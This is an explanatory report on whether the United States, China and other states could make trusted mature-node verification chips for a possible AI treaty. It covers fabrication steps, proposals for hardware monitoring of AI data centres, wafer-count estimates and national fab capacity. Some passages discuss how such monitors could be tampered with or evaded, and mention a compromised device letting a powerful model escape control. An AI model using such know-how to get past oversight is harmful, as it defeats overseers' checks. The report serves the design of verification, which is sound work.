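# Domestic mature-node chip manufacturing in the United States, China and other possible parties to an AI treaty

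## What mature-node chips are and why treaty parties might want to make their own

A mature-node chip is one from an older generation of manufacturing, by the usual convention 28 nanometres (28nm) or older. These chips run car engines, washing machines, phone chargers and missiles, while the processors that train AI models come from much newer generations. Mature-node chips matter to AI governance because states that agreed to limit AI would want to check each other's compliance, and several proposals for doing so rely on verification chips, which are small, fairly simple chips that sit beside AI hardware and record or check its use. The state that depends on a verification chip to work correctly is the relying party, and it has reason to doubt a chip that its rival made. Many countries have factories that work at 28nm, 90nm or 180nm, although only a handful of companies can make a leading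 AI processor.

No such treaty exists, and no state has made a verification chip for one. At a September 2026 summit that brought no major breakthroughs, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

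Researchers have proposed going much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the parties would verify that existing AI chips are used for permitted work, such as running today's chatbots, and not for prohibited training. The hardware for these checks does not exist yet. Harack, Trager and colleagues think states could build and install it within a few years (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025).

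### From a design to a working chip

A chip is a piece of silicon, often smaller than a fingernail, that carries transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the metal wires that join them. Logic chips compute, while other chips store data, control power or sense light, heat or movement. A verification chip is mainly a logic chip but also needs some memory.

Engineers write what the chip should do in a hardware description language. Software turns this into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, which fixes the shapes on every layer of the chip. The layout has to suit one particular factory, so each factory gives designers a process design kit, the files and rules they need to design chips it can make. A layout for one company's 28nm process will not normally work on another company's 28nm process until engineers redo much of it.

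A specialised workshop then writes each layer's pattern onto a quartz plate called a mask. A basic 180nm chip needs somewhat more than twenty masks, and a 28nm chip perhaps forty or more. The chipmaker pays for the whole set before any chips are made, and an error found later can mean new masks and another wait.

The factory, or fab, works on wafers, which are discs of very pure silicon that each hold hundreds or thousands of copies of the chip. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, and shine light through a mask to print a pattern on the coating. Developing the coating leaves openings in it, through which other machines etch away material or shoot in atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The coating is then stripped off, and the cycle repeats with the next mask, which has to line up with the previous layer to within a small fraction of the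 feature size. Early rounds form the transistors, and later ones stack the wiring on top. At all the nodes relevant here, fabs print the finest layers with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. A wafer goes through several hundred steps, which commonly take two to three months in total.

Fine probes test each chip on a finished wafer to find the ones that fail, and a saw then cuts the wafer apart. In the next step, packaging, a machine mounts each good chip on a base, connects it to the metal contacts that will join it to a circuit board, and seals it. The packaged chip is then tested again. Packaging often takes place at a different company from the fab, and quite often in a different country, so it is as much of a problem as the fab for a state that wants a chip no foreigner has handled.

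The companies that run fabs fall into two broad types. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. An integrated device manufacturer designs chips and makes them in its own fabs, usually without selling capacity to outsiders. The foundry model lowers costs but spreads the work across firms that may have no particular reason to trust each other. *Integrity at Every Link*, by Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers, describes an industry in which the owners of designs rely on outside partners, which raises worries about theft, counterfeits and malicious changes. The distinction between the two types matters to a treaty party because a country may have plenty of fabs but none that takes outside orders.

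### What changes between 180nm and 28nm

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named with a number such as 28nm. A smaller number means denser transistors. The number once roughly matched a dimension on the chip, but it no longer measures any one feature. Two companies' 28nm processes can differ in most of their details.

| | 180nm | 28nm |
|---|---|---|
| First volume production | about 1999 | about 2011 |
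| Usual wafer diameter | 200mm | 300mm |
| Light for the finest layers | 248nm wavelength | 193nm wavelength, through a film of water |
| Wiring | mostly aluminium, about six layers | copper, about ten layers |
| Supply voltage of the logic | 1.8 volts | about 1 volt |

If every dimension shrank in proportion to the node's name, a 28nm chip would hold about 41 times, or (180 ÷ 28)², as many transistors as a 180nm chip of the same area. Real designs differ from that figure, but it is the right order of magnitude. Even so, a 180nm version of Intel's Pentium III had about 28 million transistors and reached one gigahertz, which is ample for comparing numbers or checking a signature. Coarse features and few layers also make a sample 180nm chip easier to take apart and photograph.

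The dividing line is 28nm because that is the last widely used generation in which transistors lie flat in the silicon and a single exposure can print nearly every layer. Below 28nm, flat transistors leak too much current, so manufacturers moved to transistors that stand up as thin fins, and the finest layers need two or more exposures each. Both changes require more equipment and much more know-how, and the cost of a transistor stopped falling as it had before. The CHIPS Act, the 2022 US semiconductor subsidy law, later adopted the same line, defining "legacy" logic chips as 28nm or older. American officials also call these chips "foundational".

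### The argument for a home-made chip

The firmest statement of the case is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper assumes two hostile states with the best hackers in the world. One state, the prover, owns the AI data centre, and the other, the verifier, wants evidence of what happens inside it. Either can be a relying party, because the verifier depends on its monitoring devices to report accurately and the prover needs to be sure that nothing in the building leaks its secrets.

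Cankaya sorts the equipment by how much an inspection can establish. Some parts are simple enough to check, such as an optical splitter, which can consist of two glass fibres fused together, with no logic that could misbehave. Cankaya treats any semiconductor device that processes information as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it has fabricated and assembled it domestically. In the draft, Cankaya asserts this rule based on research experience and conversations with security experts, and invites specialists to say where it is wrong.

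Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, but by Cankaya's account they failed with all but extremely minimal chips. The most recent survey of the problem, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), reviewed the available safeguards from design through manufacturing and found that no single technique protects sufficiently against tampering. It recommends layering several safeguards, with the strictest assurance for the most critical chips.

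Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, propose that the parties monitor shared production instead of each having its own fab. A flexHEG device consists of a guarantee processor, which monitors an AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules, and an enclosure that protects both from tampering. Representatives of each bloc would be present in the factory, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip. Inspectors would also take a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand, and image some of those in great detail. If a share *p* of devices is sampled and *n* devices are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a thousand bad devices and a sampling rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 63%.

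The formula gives the chance of picking up a bad chip, which equals the chance of catching the cheat only if inspectors recognise every bad chip they pick up. If they recognised one in ten, the 63% would drop to a little under 10%. The disagreement between Cankaya and the advocates of inspection is therefore about how well laboratories can tell a good chip from an altered one, and Ilhan and colleagues' finding is a reason for caution about that. It does not rule out shared production, because the combination of measures that Aarne and Petrie propose is the kind of layering that Ilhan and colleagues recommend.

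*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes a milder requirement. One of its options for securing the hardware is to use a designer and foundry that the verifier trusts. It suggests that the US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program, which accredits suppliers of chips for military use, may already qualify. A verifier could also run the same computation on devices from several suppliers and look for differences. The trusted supplier need not be domestic, so a state with no fab of its own could order from an ally, whereas under Cankaya's rule the ally's chip would remain suspect. The standard such a state adopts will therefore determine whether it can take part with its own hardware.

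Chips made domestically can still be vulnerable. Ilhan and colleagues begin their threat analysis at the design stage, before any factory is involved, and a domestic fab may well depend on foreign machines, chemicals and design software. Cankaya refers only to fabrication and assembly, so it remains unclear how much of the rest of the supply chain a relying party can safely import.

### Two makers and a cross-check

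Domestic production gives assurance only to the state that makes the chip. A chip from a Chinese fab may satisfy China, but it gives the United States no assurance, and vice versa. Each side therefore needs its own chip in the system, along with some way to reconcile the chips' outputs.

Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement for a world of two blocs. Each bloc designs and manufactures a guarantee processor to the same published specification. Everything passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be useless unless the other had a matching flaw. States outside the two blocs could also rely on the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie expect the duplication to raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip, which they think tolerable. The scheme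 still needs an enclosure that both blocs trust, to protect the mechanism that compares the outputs. They suggest nesting several enclosures from different makers.

Having the device lock when its processors disagree would also let each bloc sabotage it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) acknowledge in *Part II* of the series that one compromised processor could be enough to disrupt use of the AI chip. Using three processors from different manufacturers would reduce this risk, since the device could follow the majority. Cankaya likewise recommends at least three separate computers for auditing, one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party, all with different supply chains. Fabs outside the United States and China matter partly because they could make the third chip.

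A mismatch has milder consequences in Cankaya's system than in the two-bloc device, because the AI chips keep running. Monitors on the data centre's cables compute hashes, short digital fingerprints, of all the traffic, and only the hashes go to the verifier. The verifier later picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The prover sends that data into a sealed room inside its own facility, where each side's computer repeats the declared work and the two computers compare verdicts. If the verdicts differ, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins.

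Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specified the monitoring device in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Optical splitters give the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the prover can recompute each hash and confirm that nothing else has gone out. The two sides don't need to trust the same processor. The device is only a specification so far, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that developing a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

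### How much a state would really have to make

Only a few parts may have to come from a domestic fab. Cankaya wants a system that can be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months, so the design needs no newly developed chips and could, in principle, use off-the-shelf components. This is in slight tension with the rule on domestic fabrication, but the two are compatible if a few trusted processors supervise a larger amount of untrusted hardware.

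Cankaya's auditing computers divide the work this way. A small "instructor" sends the inputs of a computation to a fast "executor", which can be an ordinary AI accelerator from any supplier. The executor never receives the answer the prover claimed, so it can produce a matching result only by doing the computation properly. The instructor then compares the two answers. Cankaya expects commodity hardware to be enough for nearly everything except possibly the instructors, which may need to be custom FPGAs, chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture. The instructors could be very simple. TrustGuard, a research prototype of a checking device that Cankaya cites, needed only 3,543 lines of hardware description code.

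A government that wants even this small part from its own fab has to start early. Two to three months of fabrication, on top of designing the chip and making masks, would use up most or all of the time Cankaya allows for the whole installation.

FlexHEG could require much more. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to double-check one of the 192 computing blocks on Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip, which would take about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. A processor that powerful would probably be a large chip at 28nm and is not feasible at 180nm. At the other extreme, three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies) need no special chips. A treaty party could thus need anything from no domestically made chips to a sizeable processor for every AI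 chip under the agreement.

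## Working out how many wafers a treaty would need

A treaty would set the number of verification chips, either directly or through a rule such as one chip for every AI accelerator in a declared data centre. Fabs take orders in wafers, so a planner would need to convert that number into wafers using the chip's area, the wafer's size and the share of chips that work.

### From chips to wafers

The number of whole chips that fit on a wafer is approximately

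n = πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A)

where *r* is the radius of the wafer and *A* is the area of the chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's. The second subtracts the chips that the round edge cuts through, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square chip. The formula ignores the lanes where the saw runs and the unusable rim, so real counts are a few per cent lower, and lower still for very small chips.

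Some of those chips will fail. The simplest yield model assumes that fatal defects occur at random, with an average of *D* per unit of area. The yield, or share of chips with no fatal defect, is then Y = e^(−AD), where *A* is the area of one chip. Doubling the area squares the yield, so 90% becomes 81%. Real defects tend to cluster, so more chips work than the model predicts, but the difference is slight for small chips.

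For a chip of 25mm², or five millimetres square, on a 200mm wafer, the formula gives 1,257 − 89, or about 1,168 chips per wafer. At a 90% yield, about 1,050 of them work, so an illustrative order of 20 million working chips would need about 19,000 wafers. This estimate is cautious, because a 90% yield at this size implies 0.42 fatal defects per square centimetre, which is poor for a process that has run for years. At a 50% yield, the order would rise to about 34,000 wafers.

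The buyer also has to allow for losses after the wafer leaves the fab. If the parties want 10% spares and lose 2% of the chips in packaging and final test, the order grows from 19,000 to about 21,400 wafers. At Aarne and Petrie's sampling rate of one in a thousand, inspectors would destroy 20,000 chips, which adds only 19 wafers.

Inspectors could sample far more. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered chips, they would need about 3% of the output, or roughly 560 wafers. The wafers would cost little compared with the laboratory time needed to examine their 590,000 chips. But even heavy sampling would probably miss a single altered chip, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to get a powerful model out of the controlled system.

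### How many accelerators there are

The 20 million figure is close to a published estimate. The research institute Epoch AI estimates quarterly sales of AI accelerators by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and its January 2026 figures add up to roughly 20 million chips from 2022 to late 2025. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for one Amazon chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*.

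These are sales figures, which differ somewhat from the number of accelerators installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that have been delivered but are not necessarily running, leaves out smaller designers and does not subtract retired chips. Most of the individual estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch also reports computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", but that would be the wrong unit for a wafer order because Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s but would need only one verification chip.

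The total has since grown. The five companies sold around 2.5 million accelerators in the third quarter of 2025, and at that rate they would have added ten million more within a year. A treaty that covered 30 million accelerators would need about 28,500 wafers. A treaty could also require only one chip for each server of eight accelerators. The original 20 million accelerators would then need 2.5 million chips, or about 2,400 wafers.

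### A real security processor at four nodes

The 25mm² chip was an assumption, so it helps to repeat the calculation for an existing design. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that flexHEG researchers recommend two open-source designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as starting points for the guarantee processor. Caliptra is a block for use inside a larger chip, whereas OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a complete microcontroller. According to OpenTitan, Earl Grey has a small 32-bit processor, a duplicate processor that checks it, hardware for encryption, hashing and digital signatures, a random number generator and several kinds of memory.

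Engineers measure the size of such a design in gate equivalents, which are its area divided by the area of one simple logic gate. OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024) lists about 2.47 million gate equivalents of logic. Memory blocks, the ring of connection pads and other ready-made blocks add 1.87 million, for a total of 4.34 million. The largest of these blocks is the 128-kibibyte main working memory, at 0.72 million.

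Dividing the total by a published gate density gives the area, provided the density allows for the space taken up by wiring. DatasheetBank's *CB65000 Series*, an STMicroelectronics datasheet, gives 85,000 gates per square millimetre at 180nm, and the American foundry SkyWater gives 160,000 at 130nm. For 65nm, Electronic Design's *65 nm processes target next gen high speed and low power ASICs* reports 615,000 for an IBM process but doesn't specify whether that allows for wiring. Silvaco's *Foundation IP* advertises a maximum possible density of four million at 28nm. SkyWater's density falls from 266,000 to 160,000 once wiring is included, and the same ratio would reduce Silvaco's figure to about 2.4 million.

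The table uses the defect density from the first example for every node. It assumes 200mm wafers for the two older nodes and 300mm wafers for the two newer ones.

| Node | Chip area | Good chips per wafer | Wafers for 20 million chips | In 8-inch equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180nm | 51mm² | about 450 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| 130nm | 27mm² | about 960 | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| 65nm | 7mm² | about 9,500 | 2,100 | 4,700 |
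| 28nm | 1.8mm² | about 38,000 | 520 | 1,200 |

These are rough figures, and the 28nm row is the least reliable. Connection pads shrink much less than transistors, and saw lanes take up more of the wafer when chips are tiny, so the true order at 28nm might be twice as large. The main omission at 180nm is flash memory. Earl Grey has one mebibyte of it, but the synthesis results include no area for it. Flash might add ten square millimetres to each chip, which would raise the order to about 56,000 wafers. A designer could use a separate flash chip instead, but the relying party would then have to trust one more part.

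The area sum also leaves out limits on speed. CHIPS Alliance's *Integration spec* for an earlier version of Caliptra reports that the design reached 400MHz on a fairly advanced process but 100MHz on the 40nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. It also reports that memory took up about 70% of Caliptra's area on the newer process, so trimming memory is probably the easiest way to shrink a verification chip.

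### What the order means for a fab

SMIC, China's largest foundry, can process about a million 8-inch equivalents a month. The 19,000 wafers in the first example would use about fourteen hours of that capacity. A small fab that makes 3,000 wafers a month, roughly the scale found in Russia, would need a little over six months to make them. Earl Grey would take the small fab about seven months at 130nm and fifteen at 180nm.

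Market share is therefore a poor test of whether a country could supply its own verification chips. A country with a thousandth of the world's capacity may have enough, while one with a large share may lack a fab that is both able to make this kind of chip and free to take the order. A working logic process, a process design kit and a fab that will set aside its wafers for half a year matter more. Finding such a fab could be difficult, since small fabs often exist to serve military or industrial customers who have no other supplier.

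A small fab might even be easier to oversee. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the manufacturing equipment so that it produces only the agreed design, and having a representative of the treaty body authorise any change. A large foundry that runs hundreds of designs on the same machines could hardly accept that, but a small fab with one order for six months might.

### Fixed costs and delays

The wafers are also cheap. Foundry prices are confidential, but a 200mm wafer on an old process costs very roughly $1,000 or less, so the 19,000 wafers would cost less than $20 million, or under a dollar per chip. A full mask set costs a few hundred thousand dollars at 180nm and perhaps one to three million at 28nm. A 28nm wafer costs around $3,000, so the masks for Earl Grey at that node could cost as much as all 520 wafers. A state that builds or reopens a fab for the purpose would pay far more than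 these commercial prices.

Designers usually try out a chip on a shared prototype run, in which several customers split the cost of the masks and each gets a small part of the wafer. Europractice, which arranges such runs, sells space on TSMC's processes in minimum blocks of 25mm² at 130nm, 12mm² at 65nm and 6mm² at 28nm. Customers receive 40 to 100 chips. Earl Grey would fit in one block at 65nm or 28nm and would slightly exceed the minimum at 130nm. A run at TSMC could show that the logic works, but a domestic fab has its own design rules, so it would have to run its own prototypes to validate the layout.

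A hundred chips are also too few for qualification, the testing that shows a product will last. The usual industry procedure takes 77 chips from each of three separate production batches and runs them hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Other tests cover moisture, temperature cycling and static electricity. The parties would have good reason to do this testing, because a verification chip that fails in service could look like cheating or shut down an expensive accelerator.

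The ranges below are rough and assume an existing open design, one round of corrections and a fab that makes 3,000 wafers a month.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Adapt the design to the fab's process | 6–12 months |
| Make the first masks | 3–4 weeks |
| Make prototype wafers | 2–3 months |
| Package and test the prototypes | 1–2 months |
| Correct errors, with new masks and a second prototype | 4–6 months |
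| Qualify the chip | 3–6 months |
| Produce 19,000 wafers | 8–9 months |

If the steps don't overlap, the total is about two to three years. Production takes a quarter to a third of that time, including the initial two or three months that any wafer needs to pass through a fab. Moving the order to a giant foundry would save only about six months. Starting qualification or production early could save more, but the state might then have to scrap wafers.

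Packaging and testing 20 million chips also takes capacity. If each chip spends five seconds on a tester that handles eight at once, one machine would need about 145 days, so a few machines would be enough. Aarne and Petrie propose sending chips to different testing facilities at random, so that a manufacturer could not choose to send altered chips to a friendly facility. This would require equipping and staffing more than one site.

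Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. On this schedule, a state that began adapting a design at the end of 2026 would miss that date. Building the mechanism into the accelerator itself would probably take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop such mechanisms, followed by another four years for them to spread widely enough.

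### Several chips per accelerator, or a much larger one

The wafer order grows in proportion to the number of chips per accelerator. Putting four 25mm² chips on each of 20 million accelerators would take about 76,000 wafers, or just over two years of production at the small fab. Having rival blocs each supply a processor would not increase any bloc's order, because each would still make only one chip per accelerator.

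A simpler chip would need fewer wafers. Ansari describes a proposal for licence-checking blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, scattered across an AI chip. Because the blocks would be part of the AI chip, they would need no mature-node wafers. If one block were made as a separate 180nm chip, its circuitry would fill about a tenth of a square millimetre, so the connection pads would determine the chip's size. Twenty million 2mm² chips would need about 1,300 wafers, or two weeks of the small fab's output.

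A much larger chip would change the conclusion about market share. One of Petrie and Aarne's options is for the guarantee processor to replace the network interface controller, the component that carries data between an accelerator and the rest of the cluster. The processor would then have to handle all of that traffic without slowing it noticeably. Suppose this required a 400mm² chip at 28nm. A 300mm wafer holds about 143 such chips, and at the defect density used so far, only 19% of them would work. Making twenty million working chips would therefore take about 750,000 wafers.

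Even with a good modern defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, the yield would be 67% and the order would be about 208,000 wafers. A fab making 3,000 wafers a month would take nearly six years to fill that order, so a state that wanted a chip this large would need a major 28nm fab.

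## Counting a country's capacity and grading its independence

A country that wants to make its own verification chips has to compare the number of wafers it needs, whether 19,000 or 208,000, with what its fabs can produce. There are many capacity figures, but they use different units, cover different kinds of chips and sometimes count the same fab under different countries. They also don't show whether a fab would keep working if its foreign suppliers withdrew.

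### Reading a capacity figure

Analysts measure a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the most wafers it could begin processing in a month with its installed machines. This figure does not depend on the type or size of the chips, or on how many of them work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, combined several commercial databases for *The chip landscape* (2025) and counted 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 were in production.

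Because fabs use wafers of different sizes, the OECD converts them all to 8-inch (200mm) equivalents. A 300mm wafer has (300 ÷ 200)², or 2.25, times the area of a 200mm wafer. A fab that can start 20,000 wafers of 300mm and 10,000 of 200mm each month therefore has a monthly capacity of 55,000 wafers in 8-inch equivalents.

An online summary of the OECD's work, also headed *The Chip Landscape* (2025), skips this conversion. It puts Tata Electronics' planned fab in India, which would process about 50,000 wafers a month, at roughly 1.2% of China's mature-node output. But the fab would use 300mm wafers, while the Chinese figure is in 8-inch equivalents. Converted to the same unit, the Indian fab's planned capacity is about 112,500 wafers a month, or about 2.7% of the Chinese figure.

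Capacity is a maximum, and utilisation is the share of it in use. Yole Group, a French market research firm, estimates in *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* (2026) that worldwide utilisation was 73% in 2025, and expects it to stay between 70% and 75% for some years. The average fab for mature logic in the OECD's data can start about 47,000 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month. At 73% utilisation, it would have spare capacity for about 12,700 a month and could start the 19,000-wafer order in six weeks without turning other customers away.

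Lines that use 200mm wafers, which make most 180nm and 130nm chips, are busier than that. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce expects the ten largest foundries to run their 200mm lines at close to 90% of capacity in 2026 (*Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs*, 2026). The average fab would then have only 4,700 wafers a month to spare, and the order would take four months. I-Connect007, a trade publication, reports from the same research that TSMC and Samsung have been closing 200mm capacity since mid-2025. TrendForce expects the world's 200mm capacity to keep shrinking until mid-2027, while demand grows for the power chips that AI servers need.

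### Common counting errors

A fab that works at 90nm may be unable to make a 90nm verification chip. *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the term "mature" covers logic, power, radio and mixed-signal chips, each with its own supply and demand. The term usually excludes memory. Power chips handle large currents, and display drivers, which control the pixels of a screen, need high-voltage transistors, so fabs develop special processes for both. In an OECD example, a company looking for a second source for a 40nm power-management chip would have little use for another foundry's 40nm radio process.

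Many fabs can make several kinds of chip, so their capacity is often counted more than once. The OECD found 244 fabs that can make mature logic, and only about a quarter of them make nothing else. It has no data on how a mixed fab divides its wafers, so it credits the fab's whole capacity to every kind of chip the fab can make. The OECD's figures for China's power, analogue and mature-logic chips add up to about 14 million 8-inch wafer equivalents a month. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026) and Yole's utilisation estimate together imply that China's capacity for all chips is about half that, or 7 million.

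The databases also disagree about which nodes a company runs. Samsung's website lists logic processes at eleven nodes, including 28, 70, 90, 130 and 180nm. The OECD found that the database from SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, listed only 28nm among Samsung's mature logic nodes, while a database from the research firm TechInsights listed 28, 40 and 65nm. For GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, SEMI's database omitted the 28, 55 and 130nm processes that the company advertises and included a 9nm process that it does not advertise.

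SEMI records a single node for each fab, often the densest one it can make. TechInsights might list the same fab at 40, 65, 90 and 130nm, with a rough share of capacity for each. A planner who used SEMI's data would overestimate the fab's capacity at 40nm and find none at 130nm. TechInsights' more detailed database covers only fabs that use 300mm wafers, so it is little help in finding a 180nm line.

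Another choice is whether to count fabs by location or by their owners' nationality. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, warns that the country shares in its *Supply Chain Explorer* follow the headquarters of each company's ultimate parent, so they do not show where production happens. STMicroelectronics is hard to classify by either method. According to the OECD, it is incorporated in the Netherlands, has its headquarters in Switzerland and runs fabs in Singapore, France and Italy, and most databases call it Swiss or Italian. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two methods in a survey of chip users, using "PRC-based" for organisations with both their headquarters and their factories in China.

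A count by location still includes fabs that never take outside orders. China and Taiwan are the only economies where foundries provide more than half of capacity, according to the OECD. In the United States and Japan, most capacity belongs to integrated device manufacturers, so a government there might have to persuade or compel a company to make a verification chip.

Even the best of these figures are informed guesses. The data providers estimate much of what they report, so the OECD gives no margins of error. It considers China's figures the least reliable and probably too low, because Chinese companies have little reason to publicise their expansion while other governments complain about overcapacity.

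### Mature-node capacity by territory

The closest available measure of a country's capacity to make verification chips is the OECD's count of fabs that can make mature logic, which it defines as 20nm or older. The table gives capacities for September 2025 in millions of 8-inch wafer equivalents a month. The shares of mature logic assume a world total of about 11.5 million, which is the OECD's 244 fabs multiplied by their average size. For comparison, the last column gives Yole's estimates for all nodes and kinds of chips in 2024, from SemiMedia's *Mainland China set to lead global wafer foundry capacity by 2030* (2025).

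| Territory | Mature logic, in production | Mature logic, planned or under construction | Share of world mature logic | Share of all chip capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.23 | 0.81 | about 37% | 21% |
| Taiwan | 2.48 | none | about 22% | 23% |
| Japan | 1.24 | 0.18 | about 11% | 13% |
| United States | under 1.24 | none | under 11% | 10% |
| South Korea | under 1.24 | none | under 11% | 19% |

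The OECD ranks the United States fourth in mature logic and Singapore fifth once planned fabs are included. South Korea falls outside the top five despite having almost a fifth of all capacity, because its fabs mostly make memory. The 27 members of the European Union have a total capacity of about two million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month for chips of every kind.

An older series covers mature-node chips of all types. The US industry's trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, used SEMI's data in its *SIA Response to USTR Section 301 Trade Investigation* (2025), which puts China's share of world capacity at 19% in 2015 and 33% in 2023, while the US share fell from 14% to 12%. World capacity rose from 6 million to 8.5 million wafers a month, and China accounted for 72% of the increase. The association does not state the wafer size, so these totals cannot be compared with the OECD's.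 The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) repeats the association's figure of 41.6% for growth in world capacity but dates it to 2020–2023 instead of 2015–2023.

In late 2023, TrendForce published two different forecasts of China's share of mature-node capacity in 2027. *China’s Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (18 October 2023) forecast that China would reach 33% while Taiwan fell from 49% to 42%. *China and US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (14 December 2023) put China at 39%, or higher if it could keep buying equipment. TrendForce did not explain the change. Its figures appear to cover only foundries, which would explain why Taiwan's share is so much larger than in the table.

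The 33% forecast was too low. TrendForce itself later reported that China made 34% of the world's mature-node chips in 2024, a figure cited by the Congressional Research Service. The 39% forecast looks about right so far. SEMI's China president said in March 2026 that the country would have 37% of capacity between 22nm and 40nm that year and 42% by 2028, according to The Financial Express' *AI boom accelerates China's chip industry growth as demand strains supply chain* (2026). The midpoint of those two figures, for 2027, would be 39.5%, although they cover a narrower range of nodes than the forecast.

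China also managed to keep buying chipmaking equipment, importing a record $51.1 billion worth in 2025, according to *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026), by the Washington think tank Silverado. This suggests that the Congressional Research Service's projection of a little over 38% by 2030, which is based on 2024 data, may understate the pace of China's growth.

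### Four grades of independence

A fab can be in a country and still need a foreign company's permission to run. The scale below grades independence, and each grade requires the ones before it.

| Grade | Claim | Evidence that would prove it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fab is on the state's territory | Site visits, and chips traced to the production line | The fab is only planned, or has closed |
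| 2 | The state or its nationals control it | Ownership records up to the ultimate parent; local staff who hold the process recipes and passwords | A foreign owner or licensor who can stop production |
| 3 | It can keep running if foreign supplies and service stop | A supervised run without foreign parts, materials or staff, long enough to complete the order | An essential item with no domestic source and too little stock to complete the order |
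| 4 | It could be rebuilt with domestic tools and materials | A working line made up of domestic tools, whose chips pass normal qualification | One necessary tool or material that nobody in the country makes |

Grades 1 and 2 mainly concern tampering, since they establish who can enter the fab and change what it makes, while grades 3 and 4 concern being cut off. Cankaya's rule on domestic fabrication concerns tampering, so a state could satisfy it with a fab full of imported machines if it trusts those machines not to alter the chips.

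Announcements are poor evidence even for grade 1. The OECD describes Intel's planned fab in Magdeburg, Germany, as one of several that databases had rated likely to open before companies delayed them or put them on hold. Yole Group checks construction sites with satellite images, which can confirm that a building exists but not which node it will run or whether it works.

It is harder to establish who controls a fab than where it is. Foreign companies built most of the capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Austria and Ireland, so many fabs there would reach only grade 1. A government can try to take charge of a foreign-owned company, as the Dutch government did in 2025 with the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia. But a seized fab is of limited use if the recipes and experienced engineers are abroad.

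A Grade 3 rating should specify duration and output, because a claim that a fab "can run without imports" could mean for three weeks or three years, and at full output or a small fraction of it. For a verification chip, the fab would only have to finish the wafers the treaty requires, which is much easier than supplying a national car industry.

Grade 4 requires deciding how far back to trace the supply chain. A lithography machine needs lenses, a laser, precision motors and its own computer chips, and each of those has suppliers too. The tracing can reasonably stop at the tools themselves, the parts that wear out and the materials the process consumes. Anyone claiming grade 4 should say where they stopped.

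### Who supplies a mature-node fab

Nearly all the lithography machines that print the fine layers come from ASML in the Netherlands and from Nikon and Canon in Japan. Canon's machines are sufficient for 180nm and 130nm. Nodes of 40nm and below depend on immersion machines, which print through a film of water and which only ASML and Nikon sell in any quantity. In Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, an executive who supplies Chinese chipmakers said that most of their lines still used ASML or Nikon machines, even if older models. Chinese toolmakers have started to replace foreign machines for coarser layers, according to TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026). Russia and Belarus have built a machine for 350nm.

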